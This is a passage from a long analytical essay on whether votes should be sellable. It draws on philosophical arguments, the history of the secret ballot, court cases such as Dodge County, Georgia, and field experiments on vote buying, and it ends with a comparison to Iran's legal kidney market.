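Umbers offers an account that covers more of these sellers. It starts with a problem for the idea that vote buying is wrong because it gives someone too much power. In one example, Jeremy argues for same-sex marriage in a televised debate and persuades 10,000 people to turn out and vote for it. In another, Ronald, a rich magnate, buys 10,000 absentee ballots and fills them in himself. Ronald seems to do something wrong and Jeremy doesn't, although each has affected 10,000 votes.

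Umbers's first explanation is that Ronald has power, meaning direct control over the result, while Jeremy only has influence over people who control their own votes. This works only if ballots are transferable, so that Ronald can cast the ones he buys. If he instead paid 10,000 people to cast their own ballots as he wished, he too would have only influence, and the difference between him and Jeremy would have to be how he got it.

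Umbers answers with the example of a business that Dominic, Matthew and Jane own together. Jane argues against a plan because it would wrongfully harm someone. Matthew has paid Dominic $100 to ignore whatever she says, and the two men vote for the plan because it is more profitable. Umbers thinks Matthew has wronged Jane, and would have done so even if Dominic had been going to ignore her anyway. People show respect for one another partly by accepting that others might have a good reason to offer, but Matthew paid Dominic to disregard Jane's reasons before he knew what they were.

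According to Umbers, a vote buyer disrespects the rest of the electorate in the same way. Tom pays Nora to vote for his candidate whatever her neighbours might tell her. This disrespects the neighbours even if Nora is indifferent or already agrees with Tom, since the deal holds even if somebody later gives her a good reason to change her mind. Jeremy, by contrast, relied on his audience's ability to weigh reasons. A candidate who promises farmers a subsidy also relies on that ability, because the farmers can listen to the objections, vote against the subsidy and still collect the money if it passes.

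Disrespect alone doesn't justify a ban. Umbers points out that saying women are too stupid to vote is also disrespectful, but that punishing people for it would deter legitimate speech and might provoke a backlash. A ban on vote buying has no comparable drawbacks, and it probably prevents worse political results. Umbers accepts that buying votes would be right, and even required, if it were the only way to keep a genocidal government out of power.

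A critic might object that the account would also condemn health campaigners who tell the public to ignore tobacco lobbyists. Umbers answers that the campaigners have evidence that these lobbyists argue in bad faith, whereas a vote buyer pays people to disregard all opponents, including honest ones. Party discipline is harder for the account to handle. Party leaders often threaten to end the careers of legislators who vote against the party, and a legislator who gives in will vote as the party wants however good the other side's arguments are. Either this is also a serious wrong, or paying someone to ignore an argument is sometimes acceptable in politics. Umbers could accept that party discipline is a serious wrong, and plenty of voters would agree.

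Tom could also let Nora return the $50 at any time before she votes and then vote as she pleases. He would no longer be paying her to ignore her neighbours, though they would have to give her reasons that outweigh the money. Umbers's objection would then be much weaker. Lippert-Rasmussen's would still apply if Nora kept the money and voted for a mayor she thought the town shouldn't have.

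## The secret ballot and pressure on people to sell

A legal market in which candidates pay people to vote for them needs some way for sellers to prove how they voted, because otherwise a seller could take a candidate's $50 and vote for the opponent.

If Nora can prove to Tom how she voted, she can also prove it to her employer, her landlord or her husband, and any of them can insist that she does. Before renewing her lease, for example, her landlord might ask to see the same receipt she showed Tom to get her $50.

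### How voting became secret

Before Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, landlords could control how their tenants voted. In 1824 the economist David Ricardo wrote of a voter under a landlord's power, "It is not he who has the vote". In 1841 Lord Stanley explained that one could forecast an English county election by counting the great landowners and considering how many tenants each had. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006), a study of how employers control votes, quotes both men.

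Elsewhere, ballots that were secret in name often revealed how people had voted. German parties printed their own ballot papers, and a poor man could often get one only from the squire's candidate. In France before 1913, officials could tell how someone had voted from the thickness, colour or size of the paper, and they passed this on to local notables, who were often the voter's landlord or employer. New York required voters to fold their ballots and made it a crime to give someone a ballot marked to reveal how he voted, according to *Martin v. Wood*. But the parties still printed the ballots and handed them out in public.

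The remedy was the Australian ballot, named after the country that first used it in 1856. The government prints identical ballots listing all the candidates, and each voter marks one in private. In *Vote for your Bread and Butter*, a history of American employers who threatened workers over their votes, Cohn-Postar (2021) notes that 92% of Americans voted in secret by 1896, and that the only states without the secret ballot were in the South.

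The new laws made secrecy compulsory. In 1892 a New Jersey judge, Reed, wrote that experience had shown that ballots alone were ineffective against pressure and corruption, and that "an enforced secrecy" mattered most. The law before the court allowed only official ballots sealed in official envelopes, so a voter could not use a distinctive paper of his own, even if he wanted everybody to recognise it.

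Mill opposed the secret ballot. He saw the vote as a trust, so he thought people should normally exercise it in front of the public whose interests are at stake. This argument has some force, since we expect legislators to vote openly for the same reason. But a legislator's constituents can remove her if she votes badly, while the person best placed to punish an employee for her vote is often her employer, who has no claim to supervise her use of a public trust.

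### Postal ballots and photographs

Postal voting brings back some of the openness that existed before the secret ballot. In *Should You Be Able to Sell Your Vote?*, the economist Randall Holcombe points out that an absentee voter can show a marked ballot to someone willing to pay for it. The buyer can also take the blank ballot and fill it in, which in effect makes it an illegal transferable ballot. The two candidates in Dodge County, Georgia, bid for absentee ballots as well as votes.

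Postal voting also helps people who use threats, because they can watch the voter mark the ballot. A husband can watch his wife fill in hers at home, and a manager can invite staff to bring their ballots to work and fill them in together. These are not decisive reasons against postal voting, which many ill or disabled people need. The state could also reduce the risk by letting postal voters cancel their ballots and vote again in person, so that nobody who watched them mark the first ballot could be sure it counted.

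A photograph taken in the booth is weaker proof, because it does not show that the marked ballot went into the box. Nora could photograph a vote for Tom's candidate, tell the clerk that she had spoiled her ballot, and mark a fresh one the way she wanted. But a frightened voter may not want to try a trick that she would have to explain if it went wrong. A continuous video would be harder to fake.

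### Giving up secrecy by choice

Freiman has two answers to the problem of enforcement. The first is that citizens who want to trade votes agree to give up their anonymity, while everyone else keeps it. He compares this with the rules that require some campaign donors to disclose their names, which people accept as a condition of giving.

Voters who choose to reveal their votes also affect those who don't. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, of whom 60 support the owner's candidate and 40 oppose him. The owner announces that he would be pleased to see how people voted, but that nobody has to show him. Fifty of the candidate's supporters do. Of the 50 workers who keep their votes private, 40 are opponents and ten are supporters, so if the owner guesses that any one of them voted against his candidate, he has an 80% chance of being right. Before anyone showed him their vote, the chance was 40%.

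The opponents have not given up their own secrecy, but they are exposed because the others have revealed their votes. They can protect themselves only by voting for the owner's candidate and proving it. Reed's word "enforced" matters because secrecy protects the 40 only when the 50 can't give theirs up. The comparison with donors also fails here. Most citizens never give money to a campaign, so an employer learns very little from not finding a worker's name on the list of donors.

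Freiman would let voters waive ballot secrecy only as part of a sale. This may not protect workers from pressure by their employer, who can register as a buyer and offer each of them a dollar. A worker who would have refused a dollar from a stranger may accept it from her employer, and the contract will record that she consented.

Freiman accepts that secrecy might be worth more than a market that pays people for voting as agreed, and his claim about principle still holds if it is. But anyone who wants to pass a law has to deal with the conditions under which votes would be sold, as well as the sale itself.

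### Ballots that change hands

Freiman's second answer is the transferable ballot, which can stay secret because Tom marks the paper himself.

Letting a seller hand over her ballot solves the buyer's problem, but it does little to protect a seller under pressure. The factory owner wants Nora's vote, whatever her opinions, and if she can legally give it to him, he can demand it. That is better for him than any receipt, because a worker who has given up her ballot can't cheat him in the booth.

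The state could try to keep buyers and sellers apart by setting up a public office to buy ballots, pool them and resell them. No buyer could then learn whether he had bought Nora's. The owner could still order workers he suspected of opposing him to sell to the pool. But he can already order them to stay home on election day, and can often check whether they obeyed, so a pool would add little to his power. A pool seems the best design for limiting pressure on people to sell, but it would not stop a rich buyer from buying every vote in it. Spending limits might prevent that, but they would bring back the difficulties with Taylor's rules.

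### What a refusal reveals

Nicolas Maloberti, whose 2019 article Jeffers summarises, argues that transferable ballots threaten secrecy even if the law protects it perfectly, because voters reveal their preferences through "their decisions when faced with offers to trade".

Suppose a party worker offers $20 for each ballot, door to door. A supporter of the party loses almost nothing by accepting, since the party will use her ballot much as she would have. An opponent has a reason to refuse. If Nora turns down $20 and then $50, the party worker learns which side she is probably on and something about how much she cares. Freiman sees it as an advantage of vote markets that prices show how strongly people feel. Maloberti objects that prices show this to whoever makes the offer, who may be able to punish anyone who refuses.

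The inference is imperfect, since Nora may refuse because she thinks selling is wrong. People also reveal their politics in many other ways, such as putting up posters, but they choose to do that, and Nora can't choose whether somebody makes her an offer. The present system also lets her lie and keep her vote. She can tell the party worker that she is on his side, accept a free drink and vote against him. If he tests her loyalty by asking for her ballot, she can keep up the lie only by giving up her vote.

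Maloberti also expects more clientelism, with politicians using public money to reward people who can prove their support. A politician now has to offer a farm subsidy to farmers on both sides, because she can't tell from the ballots who voted for her. If farmers could transfer their ballots to her party, she could promise the subsidy only to those who did. This weakens the argument that campaign promises are already a kind of purchase, since legal transfers would remove one of the main differences that keep promises relatively harmless. The law could forbid such bargains with public money, but officials would have to show why one farmer's application succeeded and another's failed.

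### Punishing threats and paying for votes

A defender could reply that the state should simply punish threats, which American, British and German law already treat separately from bribes.

A law against threats works only after somebody complains, and the witness usually depends on the person she would accuse. The secret ballot makes the threat pointless, so no witness is needed. Many threats are also hard to recognise as threats. Cohn-Postar describes a foreman at the Union Iron Works in San Francisco who promised his men about two years' work while Charles Felton was running for Congress. Barely three weeks after Felton won, the yard got the contract for a naval cruiser, which took around two years to build. Irving Scott of the shipyard later admitted that Felton had helped "to a certain extent". Cohn-Postar finds this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive. A prosecutor would have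 had even more trouble proving a threat, since a foreman is allowed to tell his men where their next job is coming from.

Such pressure seems to have spread when work was scarce. An official digest of disputed congressional elections from 1865 to 1871 contains four references to it, while the digest for 1876 to 1880, after the financial crash of 1873, contains dozens. Losing candidates had an interest in making these accusations, so the counts are a rough guide at best. Cohn-Postar prefers these records to newspaper reports because witnesses testified under something like courtroom procedure.

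Another reply is that threats would disappear because buying votes is cheaper. A vote might cost only a few dollars, whereas an employer who sacks a good worker has to replace her and may end up in court. This is plausible for a stranger like Tom, who has nothing to threaten Nora with, but much less plausible for an employer.

Baland and Robinson explain why with a model of a farm. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, and they work hard to avoid losing the extra pay. The same fear can control their votes at little or no extra cost, because he doesn't have to sack anyone unless somebody disobeys.

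Suppose the left-wing party will pay up to $10 for a vote, and the right-wing party, which values winning more, wants to outbid it. An independent farmer with left-wing sympathies will ask for $13, because he needs another $3 to make up for voting against his own side. A landlord who controls a left-wing worker's vote will sell it for $10. The worker's sympathies add nothing to the price, so the right-wing party saves $3 by buying from the landlord. The model predicts that parties will deal with employers where they can. Baland and Robinson say this is the usual pattern in historical studies, with employers supplying their workers' votes in return for money, favours or policies.

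So threats and payments can work together. A legal market would let the landlord lawfully sell the votes he gets by threatening his workers. His power depends on how much the job is worth to the worker, and Baland and Robinson expect it to be weaker in cities, where people can find other work and are harder to monitor. Someone whose employer also owns her house has much more to fear than an office worker with three job offers.

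### Chile after 1958

Chile provides a test of how much secrecy matters to such people. Until 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for a Socialist ballot. Many large estates employed resident workers called *inquilinos*, who were better off than migrant labourers and could lose their homes along with their jobs. Landowners taught them to sign their names, since only literate people could register, and went with them to vote. In May 1958 a new law introduced a single official ballot. During the debate on the law, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that without the old system his party would have had 18 senators instead of nine.

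Baland and Robinson compared the congressional elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They reasoned that if landowners had controlled the inquilinos' votes, the right-wing parties should have lost the most support where there were the most inquilinos.

| Municipalities | Fall in the right-wing share of the vote, 1957 to 1965 |
|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos than the median | 16.2 percentage points |
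| More inquilinos than the median | 30.3 percentage points |

The difference is 14.1 points. A more detailed analysis compared each municipality with itself over time and found a similar pattern. In 1957, where the proportion of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher, the right's vote share was about six points higher, but by 1965 this connection had disappeared.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody recorded how many inquilinos were registered to vote, so Baland and Robinson tried several assumptions. The results usually pointed the same way but sometimes lost statistical significance, especially when they allowed each province its own political trend. The 1958 reforms also banned some pacts between parties, and the Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, became popular with rural voters during the 1960s. Some inquilinos may have left the right because they preferred the new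 party. Still, it would be a surprising coincidence if its appeal had erased the pattern so neatly, and historical accounts of landowners escorting workers to the polls support the simpler explanation that the secret ballot weakened landowners' control over votes.

Land prices suggest that landowners had been profiting from their workers' votes. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up study which found that the new ballot lowered land prices by about 26% where these relationships were most common. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with an estate. If the workers had been getting the full value of their votes, losing control of them would have cost the landowner little.

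### Paying people to stay at home

The evidence from New York concerns payment more than threats. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically studied newspaper election stories to see whether the secret ballot had reduced turnout by ending rural corruption. After the reform, the newspapers mentioned vote buying less often and payments for staying home more often, according to Guenther's *Voting Alone*.

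The change made sense for buyers, who could no longer see how a farmer voted but could still see whether he came to the polling station. Paying an opponent's supporter to switch sides moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. Paying him to stay at home moves it by only one, but the buyer can check that he stayed away. The secret ballot therefore made corruption less effective but still possible.

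Turnout figures alone can't show how much of this went on, because there are several possible reasons why turnout fell sharply across the United States after the reform. The old party tickets had listed all of a party's candidates on one paper, which gave the candidates a common interest in getting people to the polls. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis*, a study of elections for governor from 1870 to 1910, finds a significant decline in turnout in states whose new ballots grouped candidates by office, and attributes falling turnout more directly to ballot design than to secrecy. Guenther, who used election results from 18 states, found a steep drop even where parties had no reason to buy votes. He suggests that people had voted partly because their neighbours were watching. Cox and Kousser themselves concluded that neither leading explanation was enough and proposed combining the two.

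Modern figures can mislead in the same way. *The Machine Works* argues that studies of party machines, the organisations that exchange favours for votes, tend to lump together payments for turning out, for staying at home and for choosing a particular candidate. Payments for turning out raise turnout and payments for staying at home lower it, so their effects can cancel out and make both look ineffective.

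The New York evidence also limits what can be concluded from Chile. A secret ballot hides whom a voter chose but not whether she voted, so an employer who knows that his workers oppose him can still order them not to vote. Chilean landowners could do this less easily after 1958 because registered voters were required to vote.

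## What happens where votes are bought illegally

Candidates in many countries buy votes despite the secret ballot. These illegal purchases are the closest thing to evidence about vote markets from outside the laboratory, though they are a poor guide to how a legal market would work.

### An auction in a Georgia courthouse

Freiman's price of $20 to $40 a vote comes from Dodge County, Georgia. The Eleventh Circuit's appeal decision, *United States v. McCranie* (1999), describes the July 1996 primary, in which Doyce Mullis challenged the county commissioner, Don McCranie. The two camps set up tables at opposite ends of the courthouse hall, and their supporters bid against each other for absentee votes. One buyer said it was like an auction.

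Drivers called haulers brought voters to the courthouse and usually paid them on the way home. A volunteer marked the ballots of the voters McCranie's haulers brought in, whatever those voters wanted, so McCranie did not have to trust them and was in effect buying the right to fill in their ballots. Six of his buyers worked for the county road department, where campaigning for him was part of the job.

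McCranie won by 31 votes. The 11,000 in Freiman's account is the number of eligible voters, fewer than 8,000 of whom voted. The sheriff, Jackson Jones, won his own race by nine votes. The court gives the absentee totals for both races, so readers can work out how the other voters chose.

| Race | Absentee ballots | All other ballots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff | Jones ahead by 598 | Parkerson ahead by 589 | Jones won by 9 |
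| Commissioner | Mullis ahead by 101 | McCranie ahead by 132 | McCranie won by 31 |

Jones had supporters in both camps, so a voter paid by either side was usually paid to vote for Jones as well. The court describes no buying for his opponent, Ted Parkerson. Jones got 70% of the absentee vote and clearly lost among other voters. In the commissioner's race, where both sides bought votes, the absentee vote split almost evenly.

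A state court threw out both results and ordered a new election. McCranie won again, but Jones lost to Parkerson. One would expect this if rival purchases roughly cancel out and unopposed ones don't. But this is only one county, absentee voters may have liked Jones anyway, and by the second election voters knew that a court had thrown out the first.

McCranie and Jones each withdrew $15,000 in $20 notes from a local bank during the campaign. The combined $30,000 would have bought 750 votes at $40 each or 1,500 at $20, and about 1,500 people voted absentee. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Voter Fraud Report*, a court sentenced McCranie to 30 months in prison, Jones to 27 months and Mullis to a year, and 27 people in total received sentences. The foundation's *Election Fraud Cases* records that a later Dodge County sheriff, Michael Douglas Jr., pleaded guilty to conspiring to buy votes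 in his 2004 campaign. It also lists a sheriff's race in a Monroe County where buyers paid the same $20 to $40, again mostly for absentee ballots.

A Los Angeles case that ended in August 2026 involved much smaller payments. Chapman (2026), in *LA woman admits illegal vote sign up scheme*, reports that a petition collector pleaded guilty to paying homeless people to register to vote. She offered them $2 or $3 to sign petitions, because her clients paid her for each registered voter's signature. The judge gave her 18 months' probation and 120 hours of community service. Her crime was paying for registration, and she profited from the petitions whether or not anyone voted, though Bolt (2026), in *A Woman Who Admitted to Paying Homeless People to Vote*, treats this as payment for voting. One case is little evidence of how common vote buying is in America now.

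### Leaflets in São Tomé

We can't tell from court records how many paid voters would have voted the same way without being paid. The best way to find out would be to pay some randomly chosen voters and not others, but doing that in a real election would be unethical. Economists have instead run randomised trials of campaigns against vote buying.

*Is Vote Buying Effective?* (Vicente 2014) studies the July 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off West Africa. Candidates there had reportedly bought many more votes since oil was discovered in the 1990s. In Green's summary, which has the same title, 64% of people polled said they had witnessed vote buying in their area.

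Vicente and Wantchekon (2009), in *Clientelism and vote buying*, describe the design. Vicente took 50 of the country's 149 census areas and chose 40 of them at random. Campaigners went from door to door in those 40 with a leaflet from the electoral commission, about one for each household. It explained that buying votes was illegal, urged people to vote in good conscience, and had a drawing for those who couldn't read. Vicente surveyed 1,275 people in the 50 areas before the campaign and again after the election, and also used the official results from each polling station. (Vicente, in *Fieldwork in São Tomé and Príncipe (West Africa)*, counts 1,034 interviews.)

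In the areas that got the leaflet, turnout was three to six percentage points lower. The incumbent gained nearly four points, and the challenger lost nearly four. *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*, Vicente's summary for the International Growth Centre, adds that buyers there bought fewer votes and paid less for them. If the leaflet had these effects by reducing vote buying, then vote buying must have been bringing people to the polls and winning votes for the challenger.

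People who have just read a leaflet against vote buying may tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. To check for this, Vicente had interviewers ask, straight after showing people the leaflet, about vote buying in the parliamentary election three months earlier. The leaflet couldn't have changed an election that was already over, so any difference between people who saw it and people who didn't had to come from adjusted answers. He found some adjustment, but only on some of the questions. The polling-station results, which this bias couldn't affect, showed effects in the same direction as the survey.

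A greater weakness is that Vicente tested a leaflet rather than a payment. To draw conclusions about vote buying, he has to assume that the leaflet changed votes only by changing vote buying. But a stern message from the electoral commission might also have kept some nervous people at home, or made the sitting president look more respectable than his challenger. Only ten of the surveyed areas went without the leaflet, which is a small comparison group.

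### Why take the money and still deliver?

It is unclear why the cash worked when the ballot was secret. Some buyers got round the secrecy. Vicente and Wantchekon mention reports of voters photographing their ballots, of buyers swapping blank ballot papers for ones already filled in, and of buyers taking opponents' identity cards to stop them voting. Vicente found that these tricks were too rare to explain his results. Vote buying was more common in the countryside, where people know each other, so gossip may have helped buyers check how people voted.

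Gratitude, or the sense of moral debt that Schaffer and Schedler describe, may explain why people vote for a candidate who paid them but can't see their ballots. Finan and Schechter found that parties in rural Paraguay aimed their payments at people who tended to return favours (cited in Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2017, *Temptation in Vote-Selling*). If buyers can identify such people, they don't need contracts or a way to check how people vote.

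Incumbents can often offer something better than cash, such as a government job that a voter will get only if the president is re-elected, which gives her a reason to vote for him even in secret. Wantchekon tested this kind of clientelism in an experiment during Benin's 2001 presidential election. Four leading candidates agreed to let a coin toss decide their message in certain villages. One village in a district heard only about jobs and favours for local people, another heard only about national public goods, and the rest heard the usual mixture. The promise of favours won votes, especially for incumbents, but appealed less to women and better-informed voters. The experiment doesn't show how the same promises would do in a close race, because the parties would take the risk only in districts they already dominated.

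Vicente and Wantchekon suggest that challengers buy votes because they have no jobs to hand out, which may be true of São Tomé but is not a general rule. In *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely?* (2019), Christopher Blattman and colleagues studied a campaign against vote buying that reached more than a thousand Ugandan villages before the 2016 elections. Candidates kept offering gifts much as before, but votes moved from the well-funded incumbents, who did most of the buying, to challengers with less money. The São Tomé campaign had helped incumbents, but in both countries the side that relied more on buying votes lost support, which is good evidence that the payments had been winning votes.

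Like Vicente's leaflet, the Ugandan campaign changed votes indirectly, and candidates in the villages it reached could adjust their tactics in response. Blattman and colleagues think the campaign worked partly by persuading villagers that they could take a gift from one candidate and vote for another.

### A promise not to sell

Hicken and colleagues found that similar advice did no good in the Philippines. Shortly before the local elections of May 2013, they interviewed 883 voters in Sorsogon City, a provincial capital of about 150,000 people. Candidates' workers there go from house to house with packets labelled with each voter's name, often with money attached to a sample ballot. They keep track of who accepts, and may come back with more money if a rival offers more. Candidates for mayor or vice-mayor usually paid 250 to 500 pesos per vote, roughly $6 to $12 at the time. Candidates for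 city councillor paid 20 to 100 pesos, or about 50 cents to $2.50.

The researchers divided the voters at random into three groups. They invited one group to promise not to take money from candidates, and another to promise to vote their conscience even if they took it, much as Cardinal Sin, the Archbishop of Manila, once told voters to "take the bait, not the hook". The third group made no promise. Everyone watched a short video in favour of honest voting, so that the groups would differ only in the promise.

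In *Measuring Vote-Selling*, Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2015) asked people before an election how much they liked each candidate, and afterwards whom they had voted for, because asking directly whether they had sold their votes would not have worked. They counted anyone who had voted for someone other than their favourite as a switcher. People switched more often when the other candidate offered more money than their favourite did, and less often when they strongly preferred their favourite.

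In the council race, 47.1% of the group that made no promise switched, and the figure was 10.9 percentage points lower among those invited to promise to refuse money. In the races for mayor and vice-mayor, the same promise made almost no difference. The promise to take the money and vote freely worked significantly less well. J-PAL's *Combating Vote-Selling in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, reports that 62% of those who made this promise switched at least once, compared with 57% of those who promised nothing and 50% of those who promised to refuse.

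Hicken and colleagues suggest that people underestimate temptation. Someone who would otherwise have refused the money accepts it, confident that she can still vote as she likes, and then feels obliged to the giver. This is plausible, but they worked out the theory after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't test it.

Switching is also an imperfect sign of selling, because people change their minds for good reasons and may misreport their votes. Those who had made a promise might have misreported to look consistent. Hicken and colleagues reply that such people would want to look at least as consistent about the mayor as about a councillor, yet the promise seemed to work only for councillors. That is a good answer, but voters could choose up to four councillors and only one mayor, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

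Cowen argues that votes would be dangerously cheap if conscience didn't stop people from selling. In Sorsogon City, a promise not to sell seems to have stopped some sales at a dollar or two but hardly any at $6 to $12. The races differed in other ways too, but if price explains the difference, buyers could overcome voters' conscience by offering a little more.

### Who sells

Vote sellers are hard to count because selling is illegal and embarrassing. Researchers can get round this with a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit to anything. They show one group of people a list of harmless campaign activities, such as putting up posters, and ask how many they came across, but not which ones. Another group gets the same list with one more item, a candidate offering a gift for a vote. If the first group's average answer is 2.00 and the second's is 2.24, about 24% of people received such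 an offer.

Ezequiel Gonzalez-Ocantos and colleagues used this method after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections, in *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (2012). They estimated that 24% of registered voters had received an offer, but only 2% said so when asked directly. The method assumes that the additional item doesn't change how people count the others, and it measures offers, not sales. Even so, the gap is big enough to cast doubt on any survey that asks people directly whether someone tried to buy their vote.

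Most of the evidence suggests that vote sellers are poor. In São Tomé, the leaflet had the most effect on poorer people with less schooling, as one would expect if they were the ones selling. Hicken and colleagues cite several other studies that found more vote selling among the poor. These findings support the prediction behind the wealth objection. But buyers also choose whom to approach, and a party with limited cash will go where votes are cheap, so some richer people might have sold their votes if anyone had asked.

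### Whether government gets worse

If vote buyers recover their money from the treasury, places with more vote buying should have worse government. Khemani (2015), in *Buying votes versus supplying public services*, looked for this pattern using a household survey in the Philippines. Where more households reported vote buying, the local government invested less in public services that mainly benefit the poor. Hicken and colleagues describe the finding as a correlation between vote buying and poor health services across municipalities in a single province.

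Poverty could cause both vote buying and poor health services, because poor towns have sellers who need money and governments that can't afford clinics. In an earlier working paper, Khemani argues that the details of the data and of local politics rule this out. Poor services might also lead to vote buying, since a mayor who has neglected the clinics may need to buy votes to stay in office. Or both could follow from distrust. Vicente and Wantchekon describe theories in which politicians whose promises nobody believes turn to local patrons and private favours instead of public services. Where distrust is the cause, ending vote buying would not by itself improve health services.

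Experiments can separate cause from effect, but only on a small scale. In *Value for Money?*, Leight, Pande and Ralston (2016) had 816 people in the United States and Kenya play a simple voting game in which a politician could take money for himself at the voters' expense. When the game included vote buying, voters were less willing to punish the politician, and politicians took more. A later version of the paper (Leight, Foarta and colleagues, 2018) compares paying a few voters with paying many. When many were paid, voters tolerated more taking, and politicians again took more. The economists attribute this to gratitude, generosity and a dislike of inequality.

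This fits Karlan's worry that a candidate who has already paid a voter may feel she owes him nothing more, and the voter seems to think so too. The game leaves out most of what matters in a real election, such as parties, newspapers and the chance that a politician will go to prison. But nobody in the laboratory broke the law by taking a payment, so the finding should apply at least as well to a legal market as to an illegal one.

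Vicente tested whether a leaflet campaign that reduced vote buying in São Tomé also made people demand more of their government. He gave people a prepaid postcard they could send to demand that he publish his survey's findings on corruption, and told them he would do so if half of them posted it. People in the areas that got the leaflet were no more likely to send the card, so the campaign did not have this effect, at least within a few weeks. Vicente also says vote buying may have done some good in that election, because it raised turnout and gave the challenger a better chance against a president who could hand out jobs. He still doubts that it makes politicians answer for their policies, and does not recommend encouraging it.

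### What would change if sales were legal

Freiman could fairly object that he defends a legal market, while these are all illegal. An illegal market attracts buyers who are willing to commit crimes and who may also govern badly. Many of the studies come from poor countries with weak courts. A legal market could have a public register of purchases, so that newspapers could ask why a bus company owner had bought 5,000 votes. A legal market may therefore do less harm than Khemani's correlation suggests.

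Legal prices are harder to predict from illegal ones. An illegal buyer pays for some votes he never gets. If he gives 100 people $20 each and half of them vote as they please, each vote he gets costs him $40. If courts enforced the contracts, he could afford to pay more for each promise. Sellers might accept less because they would no longer fear prison or shame. Both changes would increase sales but push the price in opposite directions, so the Dodge County figures don't show what a legal vote would cost.

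Those figures also don't refute the theory that a lone buyer could get votes for next to nothing. Dodge County had two determined buyers, and a seller who could go to prison had good reason to want more than five cents. The figures do count against the model by Dekel and colleagues, in which the weaker bidder sees that he can't win and stays out. Both camps kept paying, perhaps because neither knew how much the other would spend. Legal bidding would be more open, which might make it easier for a rich buyer to scare off his rivals, as the model predicts.

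Vote buying seems to have raised turnout in São Tomé because sellers had to go to the polls themselves. That effect might disappear if ballots were transferable, since sellers could hand over their votes and stay at home while the buyer cast them all.

Enforceable contracts would make the biggest difference. In São Tomé and Uganda, a leaflet or a village meeting could still persuade voters who had taken money to change their minds in the booth. Once Nora has signed such a contract, or handed over her ballot, a campaign can no longer change her vote. It would have to stop her from selling, and in Sorsogon City, promising to refuse money seemed to work only when the price was low.

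## Kidneys and personal data compared with votes

Brennan and Jaworski's rule, that people may do for money whatever they may do for free, covers kidneys as well as votes. In *Markets without Limits* they write that selling a kidney is permissible, that they hope their readers will do it, and that readers should break the law against it if they can get away with it. The rule concerns only what the seller does, but the strongest objections to vote markets have been about other people, such as Carl, who has to pay a tax because Andy bought Ben's vote.

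To account for the other people a sale affects, we can ask who bears its burden, whether they can refuse it, what power the buyer gains, and whether the seller is so poor that her consent means little. The answers for kidneys and votes are almost opposite. The answers for personal data are much closer to those for votes, although few people think of handing over their data as a political act.

### The case for paying kidney donors

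Most healthy people can live with one kidney. A patient whose kidneys have failed needs either a transplant or regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. In 2023 about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and only 447 Americans gave one to a stranger. Each year about 9,000 patients on the waiting list died or became too ill for surgery.

Supporters of paying kidney donors expect it to increase the number of donors. *Kidneys for Sale* (Moeindarbari and Feizi, 2022) cites an estimate that paying each living donor $15,000 would end the American kidney shortage. Taxpayers might also save money. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) puts the public cost of kidney failure at $52 billion a year, largely because patients stay on dialysis while they wait for organs.

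Ilya Somin, who wants to keep the ban on vote sales, defends kidney sales in the same Cato Unbound essay. The law lets poor people work as lumberjacks and professional footballers, which he considers much more dangerous than giving up a kidney. He adds that surgeons, hospital managers and insurers all earn money from transplants, and only the person who supplies the organ is forbidden to.

The comparison with lumberjacks shows that danger alone can't justify the ban on selling kidneys. But the two choices differ, because a lumberjack who hates the work can quit after a week and a kidney seller can't undo the operation. The comparison with surgeons is weaker, because nobody worries that a surgeon's fee will tempt her into harming herself.

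A better argument is that a ban exposes sellers to criminals. Moeindarbari and Feizi argue that a ban pushes the trade underground, strengthens brokers and weakens the seller's bargaining position. This matters more for kidneys than for votes, because a seller can't take her kidney back if the broker doesn't pay her after the operation, while a voter who has taken a buyer's money can still ignore his wishes in the polling booth.

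Supporters of paying for kidneys also have an answer to the fear that rich patients would buy them all. The state could be the only buyer and give the kidneys to patients according to need. A public office could similarly buy ballots and resell them, but it couldn't use need to decide who gets them, because nobody needs a second vote in the way that a patient needs a kidney.

### What Iran's system has done

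Iran is the only country with a legal market in kidneys. Since 1988 a patient with no relative willing to donate has been able to register with a charity called the Kidney Foundation, which matches patients with sellers by blood and tissue type. The two sides agree on a price above an official minimum, and the money passes through the foundation. The government pays for the operation and gives the seller a year of medical cover and a reward called the gift of altruism. The reward was worth about $1,200 when it began, but the government never raised the amount in rials, and by 2022 inflation had cut its value to about $150.

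Moeindarbari and Feizi studied 436 pairs of kidney sellers and patients in the city of Mashhad from 2011 to 2018. The average price was about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage. The sellers were typically poor, married men of about 30 with eight years of schooling. The patients weren't rich either. Almost half were unemployed, and the foundation helps poor patients pay.

The system has produced many transplants. In *Kidneys for Sale?*, a commentary on the Mashhad research, Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues (2022) note that Iran is the only country to report eliminating its waiting list, and that it has been widely condemned for its method. "Eliminated" may be too strong, since Moeindarbari and Feizi say that patients still wait for months, but many American patients wait far longer.

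The rules on paying more than the official price for a kidney differ from city to city. In Mashhad the foundation records the extra payments. In Shiraz they are illegal, so patients and sellers sign a statement that there will be no extra payment, and then the patients pay the sellers secretly. Freiman suggests that the state could cap the price of a vote if buyers began to offer sums that poor voters couldn't turn down. Such a cap could also lead to secret payments, and the state would find small cash payments harder to trace than a transplant.

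### Sellers in debt

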